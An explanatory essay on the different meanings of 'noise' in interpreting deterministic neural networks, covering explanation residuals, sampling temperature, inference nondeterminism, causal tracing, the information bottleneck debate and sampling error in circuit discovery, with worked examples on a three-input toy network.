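# What "noise" can mean when explaining a deterministic neural network

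## A fixed network, its explanation and what the explanation leaves out

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training sets the weights through many small corrections, and afterwards they usually stay fixed. A language model is a network that takes text, split into short units called tokens, and outputs a score for every token that might come next. Nobody writes down the rules that lead from the text to the scores. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to recover these rules, and they produce explanations, which are simpler descriptions of what the network computes. These explanations are almost never complete, and researchers often call the missing part noise.

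Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe neural networks as deterministic functions that allow exact observation and perfectly repeatable experiments. They also warn that an explanation at maximal precision would capture "lots of noise" along with the useful signal. Both statements can be true only if "noise" means something other than chance. Vaintrob (2025), in *Dmitry’s Koan*, likewise assumes that nobody in the field wants to explain every bit of accumulated noise. The essay *lurking in the noise* applies the word to the small adjustments that the original network must still make after researchers have replaced parts of it with transcoders, which are sparser and more readable substitutes. The essay also predicts that training will optimise this noise, in which case the noise is part of the computation.

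### What is deterministic

A fixed network is a trained network whose weights no longer change. Running it once on an input is called a forward pass. The input is converted to a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the products, applies a fixed nonlinear function and passes the result to the next layer. The intermediate numbers are the network's activations. None of these steps is random, so the weights and the input together determine every activation and output score, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware. A fixed network is therefore a mathematical function of its input.

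A chatbot can still give two different replies to the same question, because a step outside the network chooses the tokens. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish a language model, which returns a probability distribution over possible next tokens, from a language model system, the software that turns this distribution into text. The simplest such system either draws a token at random according to the probabilities or always takes the most likely one. Two replies to one prompt therefore start from the same probabilities. These differ only once the drawn tokens differ, because the drawn tokens become part of the network's input.

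### The explanation and its residual

Write f(x) for one output score of the network on the input x, for instance the score of one particular next token, and g(x) for the value that an explanation gives for that score. The residual is the difference:

r(x) = f(x) − g(x)

Since f and g are both functions of x, r is one too. This is trivial, but a good deal depends on it.

One form of explanation is a circuit, which *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) defines as a subgraph of the network's computational graph that is responsible for some behaviour of interest. Researchers test a circuit by ablation, which means replacing a component's value with zero, an average or its value on another input, and seeing what changes. If they ablate everything outside the circuit, the resulting score is g(x), and the change in the score is the residual. Another form is the sparse autoencoder (SAE).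 *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes an SAE as learning a dictionary of one-dimensional representations and combining a few of them at a time to rebuild the network's activations. Here the residual is a vector, the true activation minus the rebuilt one.

The size of a residual depends on choices that researchers often leave unstated. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats an explanation as a surrogate model, a simpler stand-in for a network together with an input distribution (how likely different inputs are). Whoever builds the surrogate has to choose which questions it should answer, which class of explanations to allow, and how to measure the discrepancy between its answers and the network's. The average discrepancy is the explanation's risk. The residual risk is the lowest risk that any explanation in the class can reach. When it is high,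 the class is unsuitable, which the paper calls misspecification. The paper distinguishes this from estimation error, in which it includes the variance of explanations across seeds, datasets and analysis settings.

The residual r(x) compares only outputs, so an explanation could have a residual of zero on every input and still be wrong about the inside of the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's intermediate activations. One can define a similar residual at any layer, as researchers do with SAEs.

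### An example with three binary inputs

A network small enough to write out in full makes all this easier to check. Let a, b and c each be +1 or −1 with equal chance, and let them be independent: knowing one of them does not change the probabilities of the others. The network's score is

f = 2a + b + 0.5abc

and the explanation is g = 2a. Someone has found the largest effect and stopped there. The residual is b + 0.5abc, and there are only eight inputs to consider.

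| a | b | c | f | g | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 3.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | 0.5 | 2 | −1.5 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 1.5 | 2 | −0.5 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | −1.5 | −2 | 0.5 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −0.5 | −2 | 1.5 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −2.5 | −2 | −0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −3.5 | −2 | −1.5 |

The average of f over these inputs is zero, so its variance is the average of f². Multiplying out f² gives the squares 4, 1 and 0.25, because a², b² and c² are always 1, plus cross terms in ab, bc and ac, each of which averages to zero. The variance is therefore 4 + 1 + 0.25 = 5.25. For every real-valued function of ±1 inputs, when all input combinations are equally likely, the variance equals the sum of the squared coefficients, leaving out the constant term. *Percolation of three fluids on a honeycomb lattice* (2019) includes a short proof. *Analysis of Boolean Functions*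 (2012) suggests thinking of each squared coefficient as the "weight" of the function on the corresponding set of inputs (unrelated to a network's weights). The explanation g accounts for 4 of the 5.25, or 76%, and the residual accounts for the other 1.25.

The example also separates estimation error from misspecification. Suppose the only admissible explanations are multiples of a, so that g = ka for some number k, and that squared difference measures the discrepancy. The average squared residual is then

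(2 − k)² + 1.25

which is smallest at k = 2. A researcher who had looked only at the first and last rows of the table, where f is 3.5 and −3.5, would settle on k = 3.5 and have an average squared residual of 3.5 over all eight inputs. Looking at more inputs would remove the excess of 2.25. It would never remove the 1.25, as long as the explanation may mention only a. Admitting b brings the figure down to 0.25, and admitting the product abc brings it to zero.

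### The error term of empirical science

Most people who fit models to data learn a formula that looks almost the same as the one for the residual:

y = g(x) + ε

Here y is something observed in the world, g(x) is the part that depends systematically on the recorded variables x, and ε is the error term. (Textbooks usually write f instead of g; g keeps the notation consistent with the rest.) James et al. (2021), in *An Introduction to Statistical Learning*, take ε to be random, with mean zero, and independent of x. They explain that ε is not zero because it may contain variables that would have helped the prediction but that nobody measured, and variation that nobody could measure. Their example of the second is a patient's risk of a bad reaction to a drug, which might change from day to day with small differences in how the drug was made or how the patient feels. ε also includes errors of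 the measuring instrument.

Independence is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. Two uncorrelated quantities have no linear relation on average, but one can still carry information about the other. In the three-input example, the residual r is uncorrelated with the product ac but not independent of it, because r is 1.5 or −1.5 when a and c agree and 0.5 or −0.5 when they differ.

James et al. split the expected squared error of a prediction into a reducible and an irreducible part. The reducible error comes from a poor estimate of the systematic part, and better methods can shrink it. The irreducible error is the variance of ε, which remains because x cannot be used to predict ε. The sum has the same form as (2 − k)² + 1.25, with 1.25 in the place of the variance of ε, but the 1.25 was not irreducible, since it disappeared when the explanation included b and abc. *On the Unknowable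 Limits to Prediction* (2024) argues, chiefly about social systems, that claims that an error is irreducible depend entirely on the information at hand. For a fixed network that information can be complete, because the researcher has the whole input and all the weights, and could in principle record every activation.

In a lecture on machine learning, Abu-Mostafa defines noise relative to the recorded inputs. Two credit card applicants can report the same age, salary, debt and years in their job, and then behave differently. Because the recorded details x do not determine the behavior y, he replaces the function with a distribution of y for each x. He defines the noise as y − E(y|x), the difference between y and its average among cases with the same x. A deterministic function is the special case in which each x allows only one value of y, so the noise is zero everywhere.

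Suppose an observer of the three-input network records only a. At a = +1 the score can be 3.5, 2.5, 0.5 or 1.5, with an average of 2; at a = −1 the average is −2. So E(f|a) is 2a, which is the explanation g, and the residual is what the lecture defines as noise. If the observer also records b and c, the average of f given all three inputs is f itself, so the noise vanishes even though the network hasn't changed. I think most of the confusion over the word "noise" starts here, because the reader of an explanation that ignores b and c is in much the same position as a bank with a short application form.

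Statisticians met the same situation decades ago in computer simulations. Sacks, Welch and colleagues (1989), in *Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments*, point out that rerunning such code with the same inputs often gives identical observations. Sacks, Schiller and Welch (1989), in *Designs for Computer Experiments*, work with simulations of burning methane, where x is a set of reaction rates and the output might be the concentration of some chemical a moment after combustion. They write the output as a simple linear model plus a departure Z(x). Traditional practice would treat Z as white noise, meaning values with no correlation from one input to another, and put it down to measurement error. A simulation often has no measurement error, so Z is a systematic departure from the linear model, and they remark that people had sometimes taken it for white noise all the same. Their own method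 also describes Z with probabilities, but with correlations between nearby inputs. Where measurement error does exist, they give it a term of its own:

Y(x) = linear model + Z(x) + e(x)

For a fixed network, the residual r(x) stands where Z(x) does, and e(x) is zero.

### What to hold fixed and what to draw afresh

Laboratories tell these terms apart by repeating the measurement. A replicate is a repetition with some things held fixed and the rest sampled again, and the sources of variation it can reveal depend on what is held fixed. Measuring one blood sample twice shows the instrument's error, while measuring a second patient's blood also brings in differences between patients.

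In regression, repeated observations at the same x allow a similar split. The spread of the repeats around their average is called pure error, and the distance from that average to the fitted curve is called lack of fit. A fixed network gives the same output every time it runs on the same input, so pure error is zero and the whole residual is lack of fit. At the input (+1, +1, +1), the three-input network gives 3.5 and the explanation gives 2, so the residual is 1.5 on every run. Averaging a thousand runs would shrink an instrument's random error about thirtyfold, but it would not change this residual.

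Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses the same reasoning on the test scores of language models. Let A be the score a model gets on a question x with a random seed ε (here a seed, not an error term). The total variance then splits in two:

Var(A) = Var over x of [the mean of A over ε] + mean over x of [the variance of A over ε]

Changing the seed while holding the question fixed shows the second part, which Wang calls prediction noise. Drawing new questions adds the first part, data noise. If the seed makes no difference, the second part is zero. All 5.25 in the three-input example is therefore variance over inputs. The division of that 5.25 into 4 and 1.25 depends on the choice of g, not on what is redrawn.

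So we can test any claim about noise by stating what we hold fixed and what we sample again, then checking whether the quantity changes. The table applies this test to four common meanings of "noise".

| Meaning of "noise" | Hold fixed | Draw afresh | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws and finite samples | The network, with either its prompt or its input distribution | The token chosen from the scores, or the set of inputs examined | The token or the estimated average can change; f(x) for a given x does not |
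| Training randomness | The training data, the training method and the test input | The seed, which fixes the initial weights and the order of the data | A different network, generally with a different f(x) and r(x) |
| Variation across inputs | The network | The input | f(x) can change, in a way the weights determine |
| Unmodelled computation | The network, the explanation and the input | Nothing is left to draw; run it again | r(x) stays the same |

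The same number can fall under more than one of these headings, depending on the question. In the example, if a stays at +1 while b and c are redrawn, the residual varies among 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, which would look like scatter around the explanation on a plot. But the first input always gives 1.5. The spread of the residual is variation across inputs, and its value at any one input is computation that g does not model.

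Whether variation across training seeds counts as noise depends on what is being studied. Wang lists training seeds as a possible source of prediction noise, along with prompt formatting and answer extraction. That makes sense for someone comparing training methods, who needs to know how much a score would change if the same method were run again. For someone explaining one particular network, however, a new seed produces a different function f, and an explanation of the old function may not apply to it.

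## Randomness when the network is run or probed

### Drawing a token from fixed scores

Before a language model system draws a token, it converts the network's scores into probabilities. If the possible tokens have scores z₁, z₂ and so on, token i gets the probability

p(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / [exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + …]

where T is a positive number, the temperature, that the operator or the user sets.

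Suppose the three-input network chooses between two tokens, "yes" with the score f and "no" with a score that is always 0. The formula reduces to

p(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−f/T))

At the input (+1, −1, +1), the score f is 0.5, and a temperature of 1 gives "yes" a probability of 62%. A temperature of 2 lowers this to 56%, while temperatures of 0.5 and 0.1 raise it to 73% and 99%. "Temperature 0" by convention means always taking the token with the highest score, since the formula would divide by zero.

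The score was 0.5 throughout. Anyone who can read the scores can compute the probabilities without drawing a single token, and can also recover the score from the probability, because f = T ln(p/(1 − p)). Someone who sees only the replies has to estimate p by counting. A thousand draws at temperature 1 would leave a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points on p, or about 0.07 on f. This is real sampling error, which shrinks with more draws and disappears with access to the score. An explanation of the scores therefore doesn't need to include the draws. An explanation of how often a chatbot answers "yes" needs f, the temperature and the formula above.

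Even the random draws are repeatable in principle. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026), a paper about running language models reproducibly, treats sampling as a deterministic function of the scores and a stored sampler state, so two requests with equal scores and equal sampler states get the same token.

Without that precaution, long answers diverge quickly. At f = 3.5 and temperature 1, "yes" has a probability of 97%, and two independent draws agree 94% of the time. If every step of a 100-token answer were that predictable, two answers would be identical about three times in a thousand. A researcher who wants to explain a particular answer can avoid the problem by holding its text fixed and explaining the scores at each position.

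### Sums that depend on their order

Temperature 0 takes the draw away, yet a served model may still give different replies to the same prompt. The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits, and round after every addition. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4:

(1000 + 4) + 4 → 1000 + 4 → 1000

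1000 + (4 + 4) → 1000 + 8 → 1010

The exact sum is 1008. In the first order, each 4 is added separately and lost to rounding. In the second, the 4s are added together first, and their sum is large enough to change the rounded result. A network's forward pass contains a very large number of such sums.

This explains why a different order gives a different result, but not why the order changes. The forward pass of a language model normally contains no operation in which a graphics processor (GPU) adds its cores' results in the unpredictable order they finish, so Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) rejects the common guess that this is the cause there. Multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times on a GPU gave the same bits each time.

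The post traces the variation to batch size instead. A server processes many users' requests in a batch, and the small GPU programs that do the arithmetic (kernels) split up their sums differently for batches of different sizes. The server returns the same output when given exactly the same set of requests. But a user sees only one of those requests, just as Abu-Mostafa's bank sees only a form that leaves out some of what determines the outcome.

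To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab gave the model Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different completions, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". The 992 must have diverged later, because the other 8 can account for at most 8 of the 80 versions. When the lab used kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

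We can't estimate how often this happens from one prompt and one model, but the second run is good evidence about the cause. The repair made the software slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds with the default software, 55 seconds with a first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

SGLang and vLLM, two popular programs for serving models, soon added deterministic modes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes SGLang's mode, which builds on the Thinking Machines work. vLLM has a batch-invariant mode. In September 2026 Qin and colleagues tested both. They varied the batch, how the software split a long prompt, whether it computed a position as part of a prompt or while generating, and whether it reused stored results from an earlier request. They then checked whether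 the complete list of next-token scores matched bit for bit.

On Llama3.1-8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode matched in every comparison. SGLang's deterministic mode also matched in every comparison with one implementation of attention, the operation that moves information between tokens, but with another it matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between reading and generating. On Gemma3-4B, all four deterministic configurations showed mismatches in every kind of test. Qin and colleagues' own system passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, but ran somewhat slower. The standard is strict, since one differing bit in one score counts as a mismatch, and Qin and colleagues say that a mismatch need not be a bug. *CoRun* (2026) finds that batch-invariant kernels slow down every operation it measured, and proposes padding as a faster way to get the same result.

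Moving to another machine can also change the results. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), a single device typically produces exactly the same results each time, but different generations of GPU may use different kernels, and their matrix units round in different, officially undocumented ways. *DiFR* (2025) describes a source of variation other than rounding. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, and when these have limited capacity, the choice can depend on other users' texts in the batch. On such a server, the score is a function of the whole batch, so writing it as f(x), where x is a single prompt, is a simplification.

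How much this matters depends on what is being explained. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) puts the usual rounding differences at a few units in the last digit, which rarely changes the highest-scoring token unless two tokens are almost tied. In the three-input network, the scores for "yes" and "no" always differ by at least 0.5, so a rounding difference of 0.01 would not change the choice. It is also negligible next to a residual of 1.5.

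Rounding differences can be larger in BF16, the 16-bit format that Qin and colleagues used to compare the serving programs, where neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If an ablation changes a score of 20 by 0.1, rounding could hide the change. An ablation could also appear to have an effect only because the ablated run was in a larger batch. Anyone explaining effects of that size should use the same machine and batch size for both runs, or repeat the unablated run in different batches to see how much the score varies. The same problem arises at every near-tie between possible next tokens when an explanation has to predict the exact wording of a long answer.

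### Noise that the researcher adds

Researchers sometimes add randomness to an experiment deliberately. The best-known case is causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find where a language model recalls facts. They ran GPT-2 XL three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which is correctly continued with "Seattle".

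In the first run, they ran the model normally and recorded all the activations. In the second, they added random numbers to the embeddings of the subject, the Space Needle. (An embedding is the list of numbers into which the network first converts a token.) They drew the random numbers from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. The third run repeated the second, except that they restored a single internal state to its value from the first run. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that state presumably carries information the model needs for the answer.

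Across 1,000 facts, with ten draws of noise for each, the corruption lowered the average probability of the right token from 27.0% to 8.47%. Restoring one state in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject, raised that average by as much as 8.7 percentage points. Meng and colleagues concluded that the feed-forward parts of the middle layers, which process each token separately, recall the facts.

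The ten draws deal with one kind of noise, the luck of a particular set of random numbers. They don't deal with the choice of three standard deviations, which stays the same however many draws one averages. The three-input network shows the difference. Add a Gaussian ε with mean zero and standard deviation s to the input a, and the score changes by

ε(2 + 0.5bc)

The change averages zero, and its variance is 6.25s² when b and c agree and 2.25s² when they differ. The researcher chooses s, but because the formula is linear in a, dividing the variance by s² leaves only the square of the network's own factor, 2 + 0.5bc. Real networks are not linear, so this division does not remove the effect of the researcher's choice. Also, a + ε is a value that the network never receives in ordinary use.

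Meng and colleagues examined this dependence. Noise of one standard deviation instead of three did so little damage that they could hardly see the effect of restoring anything. Two other kinds of noise, one uniform and one matched to the observed spread of the embeddings, gave weaker but still usable effects, and Meng and colleagues describe the method as robust to the noise configuration. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), however, calls the success of Gaussian corruption "highly sensitive to the noise level" and generally recommends a second, meaningful prompt as the source of the corruption.

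*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compares corrupting a prompt with Gaussian noise to corrupting it by replacing a token. In one task, the network must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Adding Gaussian noise to a single token, the repeated name, cut the probability of the correct answer from 0.481 to 0.129. Replacing that token with another instead keeps the corrupted prompt among the texts the network might ordinarily receive.

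The Gaussian version is still in use. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) applies it, with the same multiple of three, to mixture-of-experts models, and *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that fill in hidden tokens. The second paper also reports a gradient-based analysis and one that switches off feed-forward layers, and both point to much the same place in the network. This agreement supports the location better than any number of further draws of ε would.

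### Mutual information and the noise it requires

In a dispute about how networks learn, the added noise determined whether the quantity in question had a useful value at all. The quantity was mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(X; T) = H(X) − H(X|T)

X is the network's input, and T is the list of activations in one hidden layer (a layer between the input and output). The entropy H(X) is the uncertainty about X in bits, and H(X|T) is the uncertainty that remains once T is known.

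In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) tracked this quantity while small networks learned to sort 4,096 input patterns into two classes. They reported a short fitting phase, in which the layers gained information about the correct class, followed by a much longer compression phase, in which the layers lost information about the input. They believed that the compression was largely responsible for the networks' success on new data. This was part of a larger theory, the information bottleneck, in which a good layer keeps what is relevant to the answer and discards the rest.

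A deterministic layer need not lose any information. In the three-input network, the eight inputs are equally likely, so H(X) is 3 bits. The eight scores are all different, so the score identifies the input and the mutual information is also 3 bits. It would still be 3 bits if training changed the coefficient 0.5 to 0.4, because the scores would still all differ. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) gives the general result for networks whose nonlinear functions always increase, such as tanh (an S-shaped function running from −1 to 1). If the inputs are discrete, the mutual information is the same for practically all weights, and if they are continuous, it is infinite because the activations can carry the input in arbitrarily fine detail. With 4,096 equally likely inputs the constant value is 12 bits, so a curve that falls during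 training cannot show the true mutual information.

What Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby plotted was a binned version. They divided the range of each neuron's output into 30 equal intervals and recorded only the interval into which a value fell. One can do the same to the three-input network. Suppose that training turned it from 2a + b + 0.5abc into 3a + 0.2b + 0.1abc. The eight scores still all differ, but they now lie in two tight groups, around 3 and −3. Counting bins from −4 upwards gives these values:

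| Width of the bins | Before: 2a + b + 0.5abc | After: 3a + 0.2b + 0.1abc |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 2 | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| 1 | 3 bits | 2 bits |
| 0.1 | 3 bits | 3 bits |

Two of the widths show compression and two show none, for the same pair of networks.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues focused their criticism on this in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, the journal version of a 2018 conference paper). They reproduced the two phases with the original code and tanh units. Then they switched to ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and divided the range up to the largest activation into 100 bins. The compression disappeared from the ReLU layers.

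They showed why using a model with a single hidden neuron, which multiplied a Gaussian input by a weight and applied tanh. As the weight grew, the information measured by binning first rose and then fell towards 1 bit, because almost every input fell into one of the two outermost bins. They argue that binning acts roughly like adding noise to the activation, and that the networks had no such noise in training or testing. They also found comparable compression without the random selection of training examples that was supposed to cause it.

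Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby recognized this problem. Their paper explains why mutual information does not measure the complexity of a deterministic function, and proposes adding a little noise as a remedy. In the public review of the 2018 paper, they replied that their critics did not know how to estimate mutual information, and gave a ReLU example in which compression did occur. But no estimator could have settled the dispute as long as the true mutual information was constant or infinite.

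Goldfeld and colleagues instead made the noise part of the network. They added Gaussian noise to the output of every hidden neuron, both in training and in use, which makes the mutual information finite and gives it a definite meaning. On a test of handwritten digits, networks with a small noise level of 0.05 made 50 errors on average, the same as networks without noise.

Compression did occur in some of these noisy networks, after the activations for inputs of the same class moved together into clusters. Deterministic networks formed clusters too, and the binned measure tracked them. The early curves therefore reflected clustering rather than a loss of information. The amount of compression still depended on the noise level. When Goldfeld and colleagues raised it from 0.005 to 0.01 in a tanh network, the activations clustered as before, but the mutual information hardly fell.

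The curve for the higher noise level is flat because the noise blurred the points within each cluster from the start, but a reader who saw only that curve might conclude that this network does not compress. To check, researchers can hold the network fixed and change the bins or the noise. If the shape of the curve changes, it depends partly on the measurement. The same check suits causal tracing and the random perturbations that researchers use as a baseline for SAE errors.

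Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, avoided the arbitrary choice in the measurement by training networks whose activations could take only a limited number of values. Because this coarseness was part of the network's computation, they could calculate the mutual information exactly. The output layer compressed in all their experiments. In tanh networks, the last hidden layer was the only hidden layer that compressed, and in ReLU networks, no hidden layer did. They conclude that the original findings were not artefacts of binning, and that the critics were also right that some networks show no compression.

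## Variation across inputs and the sampling error it produces

Most published results about the inside of a network are averages over inputs, such as the average change in a score after an ablation. The standard deviation, σ, describes how much the quantity varies from one input to another. The standard error describes how far the average over the examined inputs is likely to be from the average over the whole input distribution. People call both noise, but only the standard error comes from chance, through the researcher's random draw of inputs.

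### Spread and standard error

Take the three-input network again, f = 2a + b + 0.5abc, and ask how much b matters. Changing b from −1 to +1 while a and c stay fixed raises the score by

2 + ac

which is 3 when a and c agree and 1 when they differ. Each case covers half of the inputs, so the average effect is 2 and the standard deviation is 1. If a researcher draws n inputs independently, the standard error of the average is σ/√n.

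| Inputs examined | Spread of the effect (σ) | Standard error of its average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 independent draws | 1 | 0.5 |
| 100 independent draws | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 independent draws | 1 | 0.01 |
| All 8 inputs, once each | 1 | 0 |

Testing all eight inputs gives a more accurate average here than a sample of ten thousand, because it leaves no sampling error. The spread is still 1, but anyone who knows whether a and c agree can predict the effect exactly. They could also get the right average from just two inputs, one where a and c agree and one where they differ.

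Some real networks have few enough possible inputs to test them all. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) studies a one-layer transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that adds two numbers modulo 113, returning the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them and computed its test accuracy on all the others.

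An average over all 12,769 pairs has no sampling error. The formula σ/√n would give σ/113, which is wrong because the formula assumes that another draw could have produced different inputs. For n inputs drawn without repetition from N possible ones, the standard error is

σ/√n × √((N − n)/(N − 1))

With 1,000 of the 12,769 pairs the second factor is 0.96 and hardly matters. At n = N it is zero.

Nobody can compute an average over every possible input to a language model. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, so the average would be of little interest anyway. Researchers have to choose an input distribution and sample from it, and the choice of distribution affects both the average and the spread.

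### Prompts from one template

The formula σ/√n also assumes independent draws, but prompts in interpretability experiments are often not independent. Researchers usually generate them from templates, which are sentences with gaps to fill, such as "Then, [A] and [B] went to the [place]. [B] gave a [object] to". A thousand prompts from this template have different names and objects but the same word order, so any part of the network's response that depends on word order is the same in all of them.

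Suppose one template for the three-input network always produces inputs on which a and c agree. A hundred prompts from it all give an effect of 3. The estimated standard error is therefore zero, but the average is 3 when it should be 2, and another thousand prompts from the same template would not correct the error.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, a factor by which the variance of the average grows when the draws come in clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a paper about measuring cultural values in language models, gives Kish's formula:

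design effect = 1 + ρ(n̄ − 1)

Here n̄ is the average number of prompts in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between prompts in the same cluster. With ten templates of 100 prompts each and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 10.9, so the 1,000 prompts give an estimate about as precise as 92 independent prompts would. If ρ is 1, as in the example with a and c, the estimate is only as precise as one from ten independent prompts.

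The remedy is to average within each template first, then compute the standard error from those averages. *GYROval* recommends the equivalent for test questions that a model answers several times. It also notes that the usual correction for clustering makes error bars too small when there are fewer than about 50 clusters. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) discusses the same problem in reading tests with several questions about one passage, and advises against the ordinary error bars, clustered or not, for fewer than a few hundred data points.

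Whether to correct for clustering depends on the claim. *GYROval* cites Abadie and colleagues for the principle that the decision should rest on how the sample was drawn, and not on correlation within clusters alone. If the claim is about ten particular templates, the data include all ten, and only the names and objects are sampled. If the claim is about how the model handles such sentences in general, the ten templates are also a small sample from an unlimited number of possible templates, and they were written by hand, not drawn at random.

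### Circuit discovery as an estimate

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, apply this kind of reasoning to circuits. The methods they study give a score to every edge, meaning every connection between two components of the network. Let x be a prompt and x′ an altered version of it that calls for a different answer. The score of edge e is

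S(e, x, x′) = [output on x when e carries its value from x′] − [output on x]

where "output" is some measure of the answer, for instance the score of the right word minus the score of the wrong one. The method averages S over a dataset, applies a selection rule that favours edges with large averages, and reports the selected edges as the circuit. In statistical terms, the average over the dataset estimates an average over the whole input distribution, and the circuit inherits the error of the estimate.

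Selecting edges by their estimated effects can turn a small sampling error into a large difference between circuits. Suppose two edges have true average effects of 2.0 and 1.9, and only one can be included in the circuit. Across prompts, each effect has a standard deviation of 1, and the two vary independently. With 100 prompts, each estimated average has a standard error of about 5%. But the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.14, so the weaker edge gets the higher estimate and is selected about 24% of the time.

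Méloux and colleagues computed the scores exactly for each input in GPT-2 small, and found that the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often close to half its mean. In the text, they report this result for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing a sentence with the right one of two names, but in the figure caption they give the task as greater-than, in which the model has to continue "from the year 1345 to the year 13" with a later year. They include a matching figure for IOI in the appendix, and write in their list of limitations that the exact calculation covered both tasks.

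The paper concludes that a component has no fixed effect, and calls the effect a "volatile random variable". The effect of an edge is not one fixed number, and it does become a random variable if we draw the input at random. But "volatile" is misleading. The length of a word picked at random from a dictionary is also a random variable, even though each word's length is fixed. The paper itself says that the effect can be computed exactly for a fixed input and a fixed alteration, so the effect is a fixed property of the edge, the prompt and the altered prompt taken together.

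In the three-input network, the effect of b has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, about the same ratio as in GPT-2 small. All of this variation comes from the rule 2 + ac, so we can infer little about randomness from the measured spread. It is an open question whether the variation in GPT-2 small follows from comparably simple rules, and the ratio alone is not enough to settle it.

Exact scores need separate forward passes for every edge and every prompt, so most circuit studies approximate them. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the whole change in an edge's value by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that value. Under EAP, the standard deviation of the scores often exceeded their mean. Méloux and colleagues describe the difference from the exact scores as approximation noise, but this error is also the same every time.

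For example, if we measure the three-input network's output by the probability of "yes" at temperature 1 and keep a and c at +1, moving b between −1 and +1 changes the probability by 0.348. The gradient at b = −1 predicts a change of 0.705 and the gradient at b = +1 predicts 0.085, because the probability curve is steep at one end and nearly flat at the other. Repeating the calculation gives the same two estimates. They average 0.395 rather than 0.348, so averaging over more inputs would converge on a wrong answer. Only a more accurate approximation can correct this error. One such approximation, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the gradient at several points between the two inputs.

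### Resampling the prompts

Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap to measure how much circuits depend on the sample. From a dataset of n prompts, they drew n prompts with replacement, so some appeared several times and about 37% did not appear at all. They repeated this 100 times to imitate collecting new datasets of the same size, and ran the whole discovery procedure on each resampled dataset.

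They compared the resulting circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. For example, two circuits of 20 edges with 15 in common score 15/25, or 0.6. The average index was 0.561 under the bootstrap, 0.790 for new datasets of the same kind and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. They take this to suggest that the mechanism is more robust to rewording than to sampling.

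These averages do not cover the same tasks. The bootstrap figure includes subject-verb agreement (choosing a singular or plural verb to fit the subject). The paraphrase figure leaves it out because Méloux and colleagues considered that task's prompts too simple to paraphrase. On the five model-task combinations that both conditions share, the averages are about 0.43 for the bootstrap and 0.80 for paraphrasing, so the real gap is wider than the published one.

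If the bootstrap imitates drawing new datasets, the two should change the circuits by about the same amount. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, however, the average overlap was 0.39 under the bootstrap and 0.86 with new datasets. The circuit's answer differed from the full model's on 66% of prompts under the bootstrap and 15% with new datasets. Sampling error alone is unlikely to shift an average that far, so the conditions probably differed in something else, perhaps dataset size. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that rewording matters less than sampling. The low bootstrap overlap is still a good reason to distrust a circuit from a single dataset.

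High overlap can also be misleading. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, all the bootstrap circuits were identical, with a Jaccard index of 1.00, but under most settings the circuit was a single edge. This one-edge circuit easily meets the minimum that Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest for calling a circuit stable, which is an average index of 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

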